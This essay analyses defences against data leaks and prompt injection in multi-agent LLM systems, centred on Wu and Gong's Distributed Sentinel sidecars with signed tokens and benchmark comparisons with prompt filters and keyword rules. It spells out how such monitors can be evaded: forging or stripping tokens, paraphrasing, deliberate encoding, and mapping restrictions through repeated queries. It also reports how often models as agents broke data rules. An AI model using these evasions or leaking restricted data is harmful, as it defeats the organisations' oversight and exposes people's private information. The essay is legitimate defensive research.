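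Most tools don't supply labels yet, so Microsoft has a gateway that adds them between the agent and an ordinary server. For each tool, a developer describes the format of the results, writes a function that computes their labels, and writes or chooses a policy. Without such a function, software can use cautious defaults, treating results from the open web as untrusted and results that require a login as private.

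As of June 2026, Microsoft and GitHub had released parts of the design, mostly for experiments:

- The GitHub server adds labels if its operator turns the feature on.
- GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent for the command line, has experimental support behind a setting called FIDES_IFC. It enforces policies for some of the GitHub server's tools and doesn't support other servers.
- Microsoft Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, includes the checks in the security module of its Python package. Developers have to configure their agents to use them.
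- The gateway is open source and supports selected tools for Microsoft's workplace services.

Developers can use Microsoft's releases of the design, which the company calls prototypes. Microsoft doesn't say how many developers use them, and it gives no measurements of accuracy or delay. It plans to propose the labels as an addition to MCP.

The account covers one agent's loop at a time, so it doesn't yet describe a monitor for a group of agents. The same metadata could carry labels between agents if one agent could call another as a tool, but Microsoft doesn't describe such a system. If different teams ran the agents, the receiving team would also need a way to check that nobody had altered the label, such as a signature.

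## A proxy beside each agent, with labels carried in signed tokens

Wu and Gong of the software company Atlassian propose a system of sidecars, Distributed Sentinel, that signs its labels this way. Each department keeps its record as a graph whose nodes are things like projects and documents. An agent's sidecar reads only its own department's graph. A message to another department carries its label in a small signed token.

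### The token and the check

The token has four main fields.

| Field | What it holds | For the Titan log entry |
|---|---|---|
| Source identifier | The department and the node in its graph | R&D, "titan" |
| Label vector | Ones and zeros that mark kinds of restriction | Non-disclosure agreement |
| Constraints | Conditions on use | No external audience |
| Signature | A code computed with the department's private key | R&D's signature |

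The Titan email takes the following route.

1. R&D's agent writes that it has fixed a concurrency bug in the Titan authentication module. R&D's sidecar attaches the token to this message.
2. Marketing's agent receives the message, drafts the customer email and calls the tool that sends it. Marketing's sidecar intercepts the call.
3. The sidecar makes a temporary copy of marketing's graph and changes the copy as if the agent had sent the email.
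4. It checks the copy against marketing's own rules. A broken rule would end the matter here, but marketing has no rule about Titan.
5. For each token it has received, the sidecar asks the department that issued it whether the action is allowed. Here it asks whether the node "titan" permits an external audience, and R&D's sidecar answers no.
6. Marketing's sidecar blocks the email and logs the violation. If every answer had been yes, it would have let the email go and updated marketing's real graph.

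In symbols, the verdict on an action *a* is

allow(a) = L(a) ∧ q₁(a) ∧ … ∧ qₙ(a),

where L(a) is true if the action breaks none of the acting department's own rules, and qᵢ(a) is the answer from the source of the i-th token. A single no is enough to block.

The question to R&D is needed even though the token already rules out an external audience, because a token only records the rules at the time R&D issued it. If the non-disclosure agreement expires, R&D updates its graph and the next answer is yes, even though old tokens still carry the old constraint. Wu and Gong's written procedure never reads the constraints field, so the decision depends on R&D's current record.

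The signature is meant to show that R&D issued the token and that nobody has changed it since. Wu and Gong specify a scheme in which only R&D holds the private signing key and anyone can verify the signature with a public key. Their sample code instead uses HMAC-SHA256, in which the signer and verifier share one secret, so any department able to check R&D's tokens could also forge them.

Even a sound signature covers only the token. Wu and Gong's sample token contains nothing computed from the message text, so someone could attach a valid token for a harmless project to the Titan entry. They could also remove the token, and then there would be no signature to check.

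These gaps matter little if every agent and sidecar is honest, as Wu and Gong assume, but they would matter between separate organisations. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (Laws, Lazou and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol for that setting that records every agent's actions in a cryptographically verified trace. In the paper's tests, an auditor that read the traces detected 98% of attacks and identified the agent responsible. Because the audit happens after the fact, it can assign blame for a leak but not prevent it.

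### How much a yes or no reveals

Keeping records inside departments doesn't by itself keep them secret. Laws and colleagues point out that agents may still forward what they have read. The queries enforce a department's rules elsewhere without copying its records, and each yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit.

That bound applies to the answer but not to the token. Wu and Gong write that marketing's sidecar receives only the fact that the email is prohibited, not the reason. But the token it already has contains the node's name, "titan", and shows that a non-disclosure agreement covers the node and that outsiders must not be told about it. Marketing's agent may receive none of this information if the sidecar doesn't pass on the token. The procedure would work with just a random identifier and a signature, which would fit the privacy claim better.

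Answering with a bare no conflicts with making the system understandable, because it leaves out the explanation. Wu and Gong asked 24 security engineers, developers and compliance officers to review sample decisions. The participants rated explanations that name the restricted item, its department and the constraint 4.3 out of 5 for clarity.

The question also gives something away to R&D, which learns that marketing is about to send out material derived from Titan.

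Wu and Gong acknowledge that their one-bit result covers single queries, and that a malicious sidecar could learn about a graph's structure by making many. In their benchmark, R&D's graph has 234 nodes. A sidecar that knew or guessed the identifiers could ask whether an external audience may see each node, and 234 queries would give it a complete list of what R&D keeps from outsiders. Wu and Gong suggest limiting the rate of queries or adding random noise to the answers. Noise seems risky in a permission check, because a wrong yes could release restricted data.

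They describe zero-knowledge proofs as an option for sensitive queries between organisations. Such a proof would let marketing verify that R&D's answer follows from a graph without seeing the graph. Generating one takes about 45 milliseconds, compared with about 2 for a plain query, and checking it takes another 2. A one-time setup takes 3.2 seconds.

Wu and Gong recommend this mode where revealing even a yes or no is unacceptable, but marketing still learns the yes or no, and their theorem allows one bit to leak. The benefit of the extra time is evidence that R&D worked out its answer correctly, but only if R&D commits to its actual graph beforehand. The published formula requires only that some graph give this answer, so R&D could otherwise invent one that fits.

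### Whether separate answers add up to the central verdict

Wu and Gong's argument that the sidecars can match a central system has four steps.

1. Suppose an action breaks a company rule when someone checks it against all the departments' records together.
2. Then a constraint in at least one department's graph forbids it (Theorem 2.10).
3. That department's token has reached the acting agent's sidecar.
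4. The sidecar asks the department, gets a no and blocks the action.

Under Corollary 2.11, this depends on the written rules being complete and the tokens always arriving. Step 2 is the weak point because some rules are about combinations.

Suppose a client complains about slow replies from a company's Lisbon office, and an agent drafts an explanation using records from two departments.

| Department | Record | May outsiders see it? |
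|---|---|---|
| Human resources | An employee in the Lisbon office is on medical leave | Yes, since it names nobody |
| Sales | Dana is the only employee in the Lisbon office | Yes, since the website lists her as the contact |

The email mentions both facts, so it would tell the client that Dana is on medical leave. The company forbids telling outsiders about the health of an identifiable employee. The sidecar queries human resources about its record, then queries sales, and both answers are yes. If the acting department has no rule of its own against the email, the verdict is true ∧ true ∧ true, and the email goes out.

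Wu and Gong's theorem needs a stronger assumption than that every constraint is in some department's graph. It must also assume that one department can apply each rule by looking at one of its own items at a time. Wu and Gong could reply that their conditions didn't hold in the example because no department had written the rule down. But if human resources added it to its own graph, as a rule against releasing the leave record together with anything that identifies the person, the answer would still be yes. The question contains only the leave record's identifier and the audience, so human resources can't tell that the same email names Dana.

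Human resources could refuse all outside use of the leave record, but this would also block emails that don't identify anyone. Alternatively, the sidecar could send each department the full list of items in the email. Human resources would then have to know what the sales item means, and the departments would learn more about each other's work.

Using the label vectors may work better. If one token carries the label "health" and the other "identity", the acting sidecar can combine the labels and apply a rule against sending both kinds of data to an outsider. The departments would have to agree on the categories and the rule, but they could keep their records private.

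Wu and Gong's sample code contains rules of this kind. One blocks an external message if the data behind it includes both salaries and personal details. The system caught 95% of the benchmark's aggregation cases, but that may be due more to these rules, which the published procedure leaves out, than to the queries.

A central store would not catch the Lisbon email automatically either. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) describes an earlier version of the system that keeps all the records in one graph. When an agent sends an email, this version draws an arrow to each recipient from every document the agent has read in that session, then checks the arrows one at a time. Both Lisbon arrows would pass, so this central system would miss the leak just as the distributed one does. A central store makes it easier to write a rule about pairs of records, but someone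 still has to write it.

*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) tests three defences, in 119 scenarios, against an attacker who combines harmless data from several agents. The agents hold separate tables, and the attacker questions each agent in turn. In one example, the first table links customer numbers to names, the second links them to purchases, and the third contains insurance claims. Together, the tables show that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test.

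| Defence | Sensitive questions blocked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent reasons step by step | 31–39% for two of the three models | 64–76% |
| Each agent also estimates what the questioner may be trying to work out | 89–97% | 53–62% |
| The agents share their histories of questions and answers, then vote | 86–90% | 66–70% |

The agents that shared histories didn't share their tables, so the result gives some support for sharing information about flows without pooling the data. Suspicious agents working alone blocked about as much as those that shared histories, but they refused more harmless requests. The voting may account for part of the difference. The attacker received a correct attack plan in advance, so the leak rates are closer to a worst case than to ordinary use.

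### Whether rewording can remove the label

Wu and Gong's proof that paraphrasing can't remove a restriction (Theorem 2.12) holds for the published procedure if R&D's sidecar has attached the right token. Marketing's sidecar makes a query about every token it has received, so an email that says only "we have improved login security" still triggers the query about Titan. A later email about opening hours also triggers it if the sidecar still has the token.

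The experiments instead used a language model to list the types of data that the agent's text referred to, and the policy check covered those types. This lets the email about opening hours go out, but the label again depends on wording. If the model doesn't connect "improved login security" with Titan, nothing triggers the question.

Even if the sidecar sends a query about every token, R&D's sidecar still has to recognize which node the log entry refers to before it can attach a token. Context makes this somewhat easier, because when R&D's agent mentions "the bug fix", the phrase almost certainly refers to something R&D is working on.

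Wu and Gong tested recognition separately on 20 cases with GPT-5 mini. For each text, the model had to identify the type of data and where it was going. The table converts their percentages into numbers of cases.

| Kind of reference | Cases | Data type right | Destination right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact name | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Paraphrase | 8 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Ambiguous | 7 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
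| Total | 20 | 17 | 17 | 15 |

The model got both right in 15 of the 20 cases (75%), but in only 5 of the 8 paraphrases, which are the cases the theorem is about. With only 20 cases, the true overall rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 53% to 89%.

A wrong identification doesn't always cause a leak. The model identified "comp data" as salaries when the phrase meant pay bands, but a check would probably block either from leaving the company. In a larger test of 200 cases, Wu and Gong compared five models in this role. A small model they had trained for it listed exactly the right data types in only 23.7% of cases, the lowest share of the five, yet it let the fewest violations through. It tended to list too many types, so its mistakes more often led to needless blocks.

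A hijacked agent could also disguise data deliberately. In *KAIROS*, Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) describe a monitor that watches an agent's file and network operations from outside. They concede that such a monitor can't trace a value through an agent that encodes it on purpose, and they assume that hijacked agents won't do this. Checking only the data types that a model recognises in a text has the same weakness. Asking about every received token avoids it because the result doesn't depend on the wording.

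*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) handles rewording differently. A separate language model receives the relevant protected records and the proposed output, and returns only a verdict of safe or blocked. This model can compare a paraphrase directly with the original, but it has to read the protected records to do so. Wu and Gong designed their system so that no outside component reads them.

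### Owners who set and relax their own restrictions

Dividing authority among the owners of data is an older idea. Myers and Liskov (1997), in *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control*, worked it out for ordinary programs. Their labels list the owners of the data, and each owner has its own set of permitted readers. For example, the label

{R&D: Marketing, Legal; Sales: Marketing, Support}

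has two owners. Only Marketing may read the data, because it is the only reader on both lists. To join two labels, a program takes all the owners from both, and for each owner *o* it keeps the readers that both labels allow:

readers(L₁ ⊔ L₂, o) = readers(L₁, o) ∩ readers(L₂, o).

An owner missing from one of the labels sets no limits there, so its readers in that label are everyone.

*APPA* (2026), a system for agents, also combines labels by intersecting sets of readers, but each label has a single set. Myers and Liskov kept a separate set for each owner so that the owner could later relax its own restriction. Code acting for an owner may add readers to that owner's set or remove the restriction entirely without central approval, but it can't change any other owner's restriction.

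They illustrate this with a medical study.

1. A patient's history has the label {patient: patient, hospital}. A program that the patient trusts prepares an abridged version without identifying details and gives it the label {researchers: patient, researchers}.
2. The researchers want to use another group's statistics software, so they change the label to {researchers: researchers, supplier}. The supplier's software can now read the data but can't release it.
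3. The software combines the data with the supplier's private database, which has the label {supplier: supplier}. The result gets the label {researchers: researchers, supplier; supplier: supplier}, so only the supplier may read it.
4. The supplier removes its own entry from the result, and the researchers can read it. The database keeps its label.
5. The researchers remove their entry and publish.

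Distributed Sentinel divides authority much as Myers and Liskov's model does. Each department decides only about its own data and cannot overrule another department's refusal. The two differ mainly in how a restriction ends. In Myers and Liskov's model, an owner relaxes the label on one copy of the data, whereas in Distributed Sentinel, R&D changes its graph and from then on approves every text with a Titan token, including drafts written months earlier.

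Myers and Liskov have a compiler check most flows before the program runs, partly because a refusal at run time can reveal something about the data. A sidecar has to check at run time because an agent decides its steps as it goes. When the sidecar blocks an email, anyone who controls the agent learns that the agent has read something restricted. Myers and Liskov accept a comparable leak in their example of a password checker, which returns only whether a guess is right. Someone could find a password by trying every possibility, but the checker's programmer may judge that each answer reveals little enough to be acceptable.

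Their labels wouldn't stop the Lisbon email either. If human resources and sales both allow everyone to read their records, the joined label allows everyone too. The medical study has the same weakness at its last step. Myers and Liskov say that publication is acceptable if the study has enough patients that nobody can extract information about any one of them. The label gives the researchers the authority to publish, but they must judge whether there are enough patients.

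## Accuracy and delay against prompt filters and keyword rules

Distributed Sentinel needs a record graph for every department, a sidecar for every agent and a system of signed tokens. A prompt filter or a list of forbidden words is much easier to install, so the extra components are worthwhile only if they stop more leaks without blocking much more ordinary work. Wu and Gong compared all three approaches on PhantomEcosystem, the benchmark they also used to measure how often agents break other departments' rules.

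### The benchmark and the measures

Of the 200 workflows in PhantomEcosystem, 160 can end in a violation (Wu and Gong call these attacks) and 40 are legitimate controls. Wu and Gong wrote templates for the main kinds of violation, had a language model vary the wording, and had people review the results. To make a control, they kept the messages of a violating scenario similar but changed the audience or the action so that the rules allowed it, which means a defence has to tell apart workflows with similar messages.

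The prompt filter in the results is GPT-5.4, which judges one action at a time without information from other departments. Wu and Gong also list "prompt filtering" as a baseline, but there it means safety instructions in each agent's own prompt, and the results table has no row for that. The keyword rules match the names of sensitive data types.

Let TP be the number of violations a defence blocks, FN the number it lets through, and FP the number of legitimate actions it blocks. Then

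precision = TP / (TP + FP),

recall = TP / (TP + FN),

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

Precision is the share of blocked actions that were violations, and recall is the share of violations that the defence blocked. F1 is high only if both are high. It does not count legitimate actions that the defence correctly allows.

The precision, recall and F1 figures for the three defences in the table below come from Wu and Gong. The last two columns and the last row are calculated from those figures.

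| Defence | Precision | Recall | F1 | Violations blocked, of 160 | Controls blocked, of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed Sentinel | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 154 | 10 to 12 |
| Prompt filter | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 118 | 0 |
| Keyword rules | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.65 | 77 | 0 |
| Block everything | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 160 | 40 |

Wu and Gong don't report how many legitimate control workflows Distributed Sentinel blocked, but the most likely number is 11, which matches every figure they do report after rounding. A recall of 0.96 means it blocked about 154 violations and missed six. A precision of 0.93 means those 154 were 93% of the workflows it blocked, so it blocked about 166 in total, including about 12 controls. Wu and Gong also report that 92% of its decisions were correct, which means about 16 were wrong. Six of those were the missed violations, so the other 10 were blocked controls.

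Distributed Sentinel blocked more than a quarter of the legitimate workflows, while the two simpler defences blocked none. The F1 scores don't show this because the benchmark has four violations for every legitimate case. A defence that blocked every action would get a higher F1 than the prompt filter.

The average of recall and the share of controls allowed is a fairer summary for a benchmark with so few controls. Blocking everything would score 0.50. Distributed Sentinel and the prompt filter do about equally well, at about 0.85 (0.83 to 0.86, depending on the number of blocked controls) and 0.87, while the keyword rules score 0.74. Distributed Sentinel misses fewer leaks than the prompt filter but blocks more controls, so a company that fears leaks far more than interruptions could reasonably prefer it.

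Participants in Wu and Gong's user study estimated that the system would block less than 2% of legitimate operations, but they had little basis for that estimate. Of the 50 decisions they reviewed, 30 were correct blocks, 10 were correct approvals and 10 were ambiguous, so none was a clear example of the system wrongly blocking a legitimate action.

### Recall by category

The table starts with the categories in which Distributed Sentinel's lead over the prompt filter is largest.

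| Category | Distributed Sentinel | Prompt filter | Keyword rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side-channel | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Token manipulation | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Multi-hop | 100% | 80% | 65% |
| Cross-organisation | 100% | 80% | 60% |
| Aggregation | 95% | 85% | 50% |
| Data reconstruction | 95% | 85% | 50% |
| Direct leak | 100% | 95% | 65% |
| Scope creep | 95% | 90% | 65% |
| Time-series | 90% | 90% | 35% |

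Wu and Gong don't give the size of each category. The calculations below assume 10 cases of cross-organisation flows, 10 of token manipulation and 20 of everything else, because with these sizes the category rates reproduce the overall recall of all three defences.

Distributed Sentinel blocked 36 more violations than the prompt filter, and 19 of the 36 were side-channel cases, in which agents combine harmless-looking data to infer something sensitive. Without these cases, Distributed Sentinel's F1 is about 0.94 and the prompt filter's is 0.91. The gap shrinks from 0.10 to 0.03, so most of the F1 advantage comes from side-channel cases.

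Wu and Gong explain that the side-channel workflows use an action called "correlate", which neither of the simpler defences can recognise as dangerous. The sample code in their appendix begins with a dedicated test for side-channel attacks, followed by rules that check for privilege escalation, confidential data written to a wiki, accumulated risk above a threshold, and dangerous combinations of data. These rules closely resemble the kinds of violation in the researchers' templates. The sample code doesn't show how the side-channel test works. If it looks for the "correlate" action, a keyword list with that word added might have caught the same cases, and the result would be weak evidence about side channels in a real company, where the step wouldn't be labelled.

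The multi-hop and cross-organisation cases, where data passes through several agents or between organisations as in the Titan leak, are better evidence for carrying labels between agents. Distributed Sentinel caught all of these cases, while the prompt filter missed a fifth.

The prompt filter did surprisingly well for a check that lacks the other departments' facts. By Wu and Gong's theorem, its miss rate and false-positive rate must add up to 1 on pairs of cases that look the same to it. Its actual rates add up to 0.26, and Distributed Sentinel's to about 0.31. Most violations in PhantomEcosystem must therefore differ from the controls in some way that is detectable without those facts, perhaps in the destination. The benchmark tests ordinary judgement as well as the handling of missing facts, and the prompt filter can do well on cases that need only judgement.

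### When violations are rare

Four out of five workflows in PhantomEcosystem are violations, a share far higher than a working company should expect. Unrealistically high shares are common in this field. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases, and that none of the eleven varied that share.

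It matters because precision depends on it. If π is the share of actions that are violations, R the recall and F the false-positive rate, then

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

Suppose a company's agents take 1,000 actions, 10 of which are violations, and each defence makes errors at the same rates as on the benchmark. The results below are calculated from these assumptions.

| Defence | Violations blocked, of 10 | Legitimate actions blocked, of 990 | Share of blocks that are right |
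|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed Sentinel | 9.6 | about 270 | 3% |
| Prompt filter | 7.4 | 0 | 100% |
| Keyword rules | 4.8 | 0 | 100% |

Distributed Sentinel would stop about two more leaks than the prompt filter, but for each of those it would block about 120 legitimate actions. Few companies would keep such a system running, and people who had to review the blocked actions would soon stop reading them.

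This calculation probably makes Distributed Sentinel look worse than it is, because Wu and Gong designed the controls to resemble violations, and most office work doesn't. Abbasi and colleagues tested a simple detector of hijacked agents, which flagged 12% of ordinary harmless runs but 39% of harmless runs built to look suspicious. With attacks in 2% of runs, its precision was 0.117 if all the harmless runs were ordinary and 0.039 if all were built to look suspicious. Distributed Sentinel's false-positive rate on everyday email could also be well below a quarter, but Wu and Gong didn't measure it.

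Forty controls are also too few to show that the simpler defences are safe to use. Zero blocks out of 40 is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true false-positive rate of up to about 9%, which would be 87 of the 990 legitimate actions. For Distributed Sentinel, 11 out of 40 is compatible with any rate from 16% to 43%. These ranges don't overlap, so we can be fairly confident that Distributed Sentinel blocks more legitimate actions than the prompt filter on cases like these. But this test can't show whether the prompt filter's rate is 0.1% or 5%. If one action in 100 is a violation, a defence needs a false-positive rate of about 1% or lower for at least half of its blocks to be right. To be 95% confident of a rate below 1%, testers would need about 300 controls with no wrongful blocks.

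The keyword rules' perfect precision, in particular, may not carry over to other settings. *StepShield* (2026) tested pattern rules on traces of agents that had misbehaved and found a false-positive rate of 78%, compared with 5.6% for a language model acting as judge. With violations making up 8.1% of the test set, 91% of the rules' alerts and about 40% of the judge's were false.

In their paper on the earlier, central version of their system, Wu and Gong used a similar baseline that looked for sums of money, low percentages and words such as "salary", "margin" and "postmortem". Its recall was 0.40, mostly because the decisive facts, such as a document's intended audience, never appeared in the text it inspected. They warned that the baseline does not represent commercial software for preventing data loss, which adds trained classifiers and information about the organisation.

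### Better information or a better method

Wu and Gong removed parts of Distributed Sentinel one at a time to see how much each contributes.

| Configuration | F1 |
|---|---|
| Full system | 0.95 |
| Without the simulation of the action on a copy of the graph | 0.86 |
| Without the history of the session | 0.83 |
| Without the step that links text to items in the graph | 0.79 |
| Without queries to other departments | 0.62 |
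| Without tokens | 0.53 |

An F1 of 0.53 means that the system without tokens blocked only about 58 to 72 of the 160 violations, depending on how many controls it also blocked, which is fewer than the keyword rules caught. This large fall is expected because, without a token, the acting sidecar can't identify where the data came from and so can't determine which department to query. The experiment shows that the system depends on information about the data's origin, but it can't show that signed tokens are a better way to deliver that information than, say, a shared database.

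Another of Wu and Gong's results suggests that the information a checker has matters more than its method. To check the benchmark's labels, they built PolicyChecker, a conventional rule engine with nine rules. It has access to the sensitivity and owner of 82 data types, the department of every agent, the risk class of 15 external destinations, and a table of which departments may share data. It uses no tokens or queries between departments. Its verdicts matched the labels in 197 of the 200 cases (98.5%), compared with about 92% for Distributed Sentinel.

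The comparison isn't quite fair to Distributed Sentinel, because PolicyChecker receives the facts of each workflow in structured form, while a sidecar has to work out from free text which data an agent is referring to. PolicyChecker also pools metadata from every department, which Distributed Sentinel was designed to avoid. Still, nearly every label follows from a few simple rules once the metadata is available, and the prompt filter had none of it. Testing GPT-5.4 with the same tables would show whether the prompt filter did worse than Distributed Sentinel because its method was worse or because it had less information.

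PolicyChecker may also have helped produce some of the results for Distributed Sentinel. In one of the end-to-end tests, a language model extracted the data types from the agent's text, and a "policy checker" then decided whether the flow broke a rule. If this was PolicyChecker, the detector used nearly the same rules as those behind the labels, so the test would measure how well the model extracts data types but not whether the rules would suit another company.

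In their paper on the central version, Wu and Gong tested how much detection depends on the information in the system's graph. They deleted entities such as people and documents at random and measured how many violations the system still detected. Recall fell from 100% to an average of 87% with 90% of the entities left, and to 52% with half left. Removing only the labels for how widely each item may circulate cut recall to 40%. They conclude that building a complete and current record is harder, and more important, than writing clever rules. The 100% starting point applies to the cases as designed; on what the agents actually did, the complete system missed 37 of 304 violations.

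The same paper has some evidence on safety instructions in the agents' prompts, the kind of prompt filter that has no result on PhantomEcosystem. General company rules in the prompt, without facts about particular files and people, reduced violations from 95.3% to 40.7% of the risky cases across five models. The effect varied a lot by model, with violations remaining in 25% of the cases for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 85% for GPT-5.4 nano.

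### The missing central monitor

Wu and Gong include a central interceptor among their baselines but report no result for it, so their results don't show how cooperating sidecars compare with one central monitor. The interceptor would have had only part of the departments' records, on the grounds that real companies can't share everything. A low score therefore wouldn't have shown that a central monitor with full access is worse than sidecars.

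PolicyChecker's 98.5% is the nearest substitute on PhantomEcosystem. On the earlier paper's smaller benchmark, with 60 risky and 60 safe cases for each of five models, Wu and Gong's central system caught 88% of the violations and wrongly blocked 5 of the 295 safe runs, or 1.7%. This false-positive rate is far lower than the sidecars', although the cases and the agents' tasks differed. The gap is possibly because the central system mostly looks up the exact files an agent has opened, while the sidecars also have to recognise references in free text.

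### Violations that remain with each model

Wu and Gong also applied Distributed Sentinel to the decisions of the eight models whose unassisted violation rates they had measured. The values in the last column are calculated.

| Model | Violations without enforcement | Violations with enforcement | Share of violations stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.8% | 5.6% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.2% | 5.0% | 76% |
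| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.9% | 3.8% | 83% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40.6% | 3.1% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.1% | 6.2% | 86% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.8% | 5.0% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 88.1% | 4.4% | 95% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 97.5% | 5.0% | 95% |

The final rates are all between 3% and 6%, so with enforcement it hardly matters which model a company uses. The agent's caution and the sidecar's check overlap more than Wu and Gong suggest by calling them complementary. If Distributed Sentinel had missed 5% of Opus 4.6's 22 violations, as it did with GPT-5.4-mini's, about one would have remained, but nine did. A plausible explanation is that a cautious model declines the obvious cases, and the violations it still commits involve vague references that the sidecar can't recognise either. Wu and Gong attribute most of the remaining violations to such references.

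The Opus 4.6 row is the least reliable because the rates by category imply only six violations before enforcement, fewer than the nine reported afterward. The test also leaves out the legitimate workflows, so it shows only the benefit of enforcement.

### Where the 106 milliseconds go

Distributed Sentinel adds about 106 milliseconds to each action it checks, measured on one Nvidia A100, a data-centre accelerator.

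| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Find items in the records that the text might refer to | 12 ms |
| Choose among them with a small language model | 78 ms |
| Copy the local graph | 4.0 ms |
| Read and validate the tokens | 2.4 ms |
| Check the local rules | 2.8 ms |
| Query the other sidecars | 6.3 ms |
| Decide and record the decision | 0.3 ms |

The first two steps extract entities and take 90 milliseconds, and the other five handle verification and take about 16. Most of the delay therefore comes from interpreting language, and querying other departments adds little. The queries run in parallel, so the slowest sidecar determines the wait. If the departments are in different data centres, 6.3 milliseconds could be too low an estimate.

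Wu and Gong compare the delay with an agent's response time, which they say is typically 500 to 2,000 milliseconds. They put the overhead at 5% to 18%, but this counts only the extraction. With verification included, it is 5% to 21%. The overhead may be lower for current agents. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026), a paper on a guard that can ask the user for help, measured 3.75 seconds per step for an agent running on GPT-5.5. A delay of 106 milliseconds would add about 3% to that.

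As the number of agents rose from 4 to 64, F1 fell from 0.95 to 0.92 and the reported delay rose from 3.2 to 12.3 milliseconds. These delays are hard to interpret because even the longest is shorter than the 15.8 milliseconds reported for a single verification, and Wu and Gong don't explain which steps the figures include.

They also name the average delay per decision as one of their measures but give no figure for the prompt filter or the keyword rules. The paper therefore measures what Distributed Sentinel costs, without showing whether a company would save or lose time by choosing it over the alternatives. Other papers give a rough idea:

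- Pattern matching takes less than 1 millisecond in *Parallax* (2026), which describes a layered guard for agents. The same guard's language-model evaluator takes about 2.1 seconds.
- Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, report less than 10 milliseconds per run for checks on the origin of each argument, and 1.2 seconds for each call to a judge model.
- *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026) gives about 490 to 2,200 milliseconds for several judge models.
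- In *SAFETY SENTRY*, the guard that explains its verdicts takes 1.57 seconds per step, while Llama Guard 3 8B, which answers only safe or unsafe, takes 0.15 seconds.

These systems ran on different hardware and did different jobs, so only the orders of magnitude are comparable. Keyword rules are probably about a hundred times faster than Distributed Sentinel. A prompt filter that calls a large model such as GPT-5.4 is probably several times slower than Distributed Sentinel, though one that uses a small guard model could come close to its speed. A designer can reduce the average delay by reserving the slow check for doubtful cases. Sequeira and colleagues' system calls its judge model on only 3.1% of actions, which lowers the average delay to 73 milliseconds per run.

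Distributed Sentinel's speed depends on a very small extraction model (0.6 billion parameters), which may reduce accuracy. In Wu and Gong's comparison of five models for this step, with GPT-5.4-nano as the working agent, the small model had the lowest precision, 0.883, and the lowest recall, 0.944. These figures imply that the system stopped about 20 of the 40 controls with the small model, compared with 13 to 15 with the larger ones, although some of the stops may have been the agent's own refusals. The precision and recall are also lower than the 0.93 and 0.96 in the main results, which Wu and Gong say came from the same small model.

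Their claim that the small model let the fewest violations through is also doubtful. They report that it missed 2.9%, but its recall of 0.944 means it missed 5.6%, the most of the five models. The two figures are consistent for the other four.

Marketing's sidecar could avoid most of the 90 milliseconds by querying R&D about every token it has received instead of interpreting the email. The check would then take about 16 milliseconds, but it would block more harmless messages, such as the one about opening hours.

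## Experiments that compare agent-level and system-level guards

A check outside the agents may outperform one inside because attackers can't reach it as easily, because it has more information, or because it uses a better method. Wu and Gong's test on PhantomEcosystem changed all three at once, and SafeFlow read records that the guards it was compared with did not. Researchers could test placement alone in the Titan case by giving a model R&D's list of restricted names and having it check outgoing messages, once as part of marketing's agent and once in a proxy that the agent can't alter. Six experiments from 2026 compare different kinds of guard. None isolates placement this way, but each separates some of the factors.

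### MAS-Guard with one layer at a time

MAS-Guard has a guard on each agent and a separate layer that checks the messages between agents. Kachuee and colleagues tested each of the two with the other switched off.

The guard on each agent uses a language model, separate from the agent's own, for three checks:

- whether the user's message tries to override the agent's instructions;
- whether a tool's result contains planted instructions;
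- whether a tool call that could change something serves the user's task.

The system layer uses a written contract for each agent that lists its role, the message formats and topics it may handle, and its capabilities. When one agent sends a message to another, ordinary code checks that the route, format and capabilities are allowed. A language model then compares the content with the sender's and receiver's contracts. For example, if one agent queries a database and another sends notifications, the code can stop the database agent from contacting the email service directly, and the model can stop a request to notify someone the user didn't name. The layer doesn't keep labels, so it checks the content of each message but not where the data came from.

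The table shows how often attacks succeeded when the agents ran on GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI model. The figures for the two groups of benchmarks are calculated from each benchmark's results and number of cases.

| Guards switched on | Four multi-agent benchmarks | Two single-agent benchmarks | All six |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0% | 38.1% | 27.1% |
| Guard on each agent | 10.8% | 5.3% | 7.8% |
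| Contracts, code checks only | 13.3% | 37.4% | 26.4% |
| Contracts, model checks only | 5.5% | 35.3% | 21.7% |
| Contracts, both kinds of check | 5.1% | 36.2% | 22.0% |
| Guard on each agent and code checks | 10.4% | 5.4% | 7.7% |
| Guard on each agent and model checks | 5.2% | 5.0% | 5.1% |
| Everything | 5.0% | 4.7% | 4.8% |

On the multi-agent benchmarks, the contracts alone did almost as well as the full system, while the guard on each agent stopped less than a quarter of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Over all six benchmarks, the guard on each agent seems far more useful than the contracts, but more than half of the attacks come from the single-agent benchmarks, where there are no messages between agents to check. In one of these, the contract contains no restrictions at all.

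AgentLeak provides good evidence that checking messages between agents matters, but weaker evidence about where the check should run. In one case, an assistant sent a reviewer a draft letter containing a social security number. The assistant's own guard let the letter through, and the contract check blocked it. But the guard didn't check outgoing messages and had no access to the contract. An agent-level guard that checked outgoing messages against the contract might have blocked the letter too.

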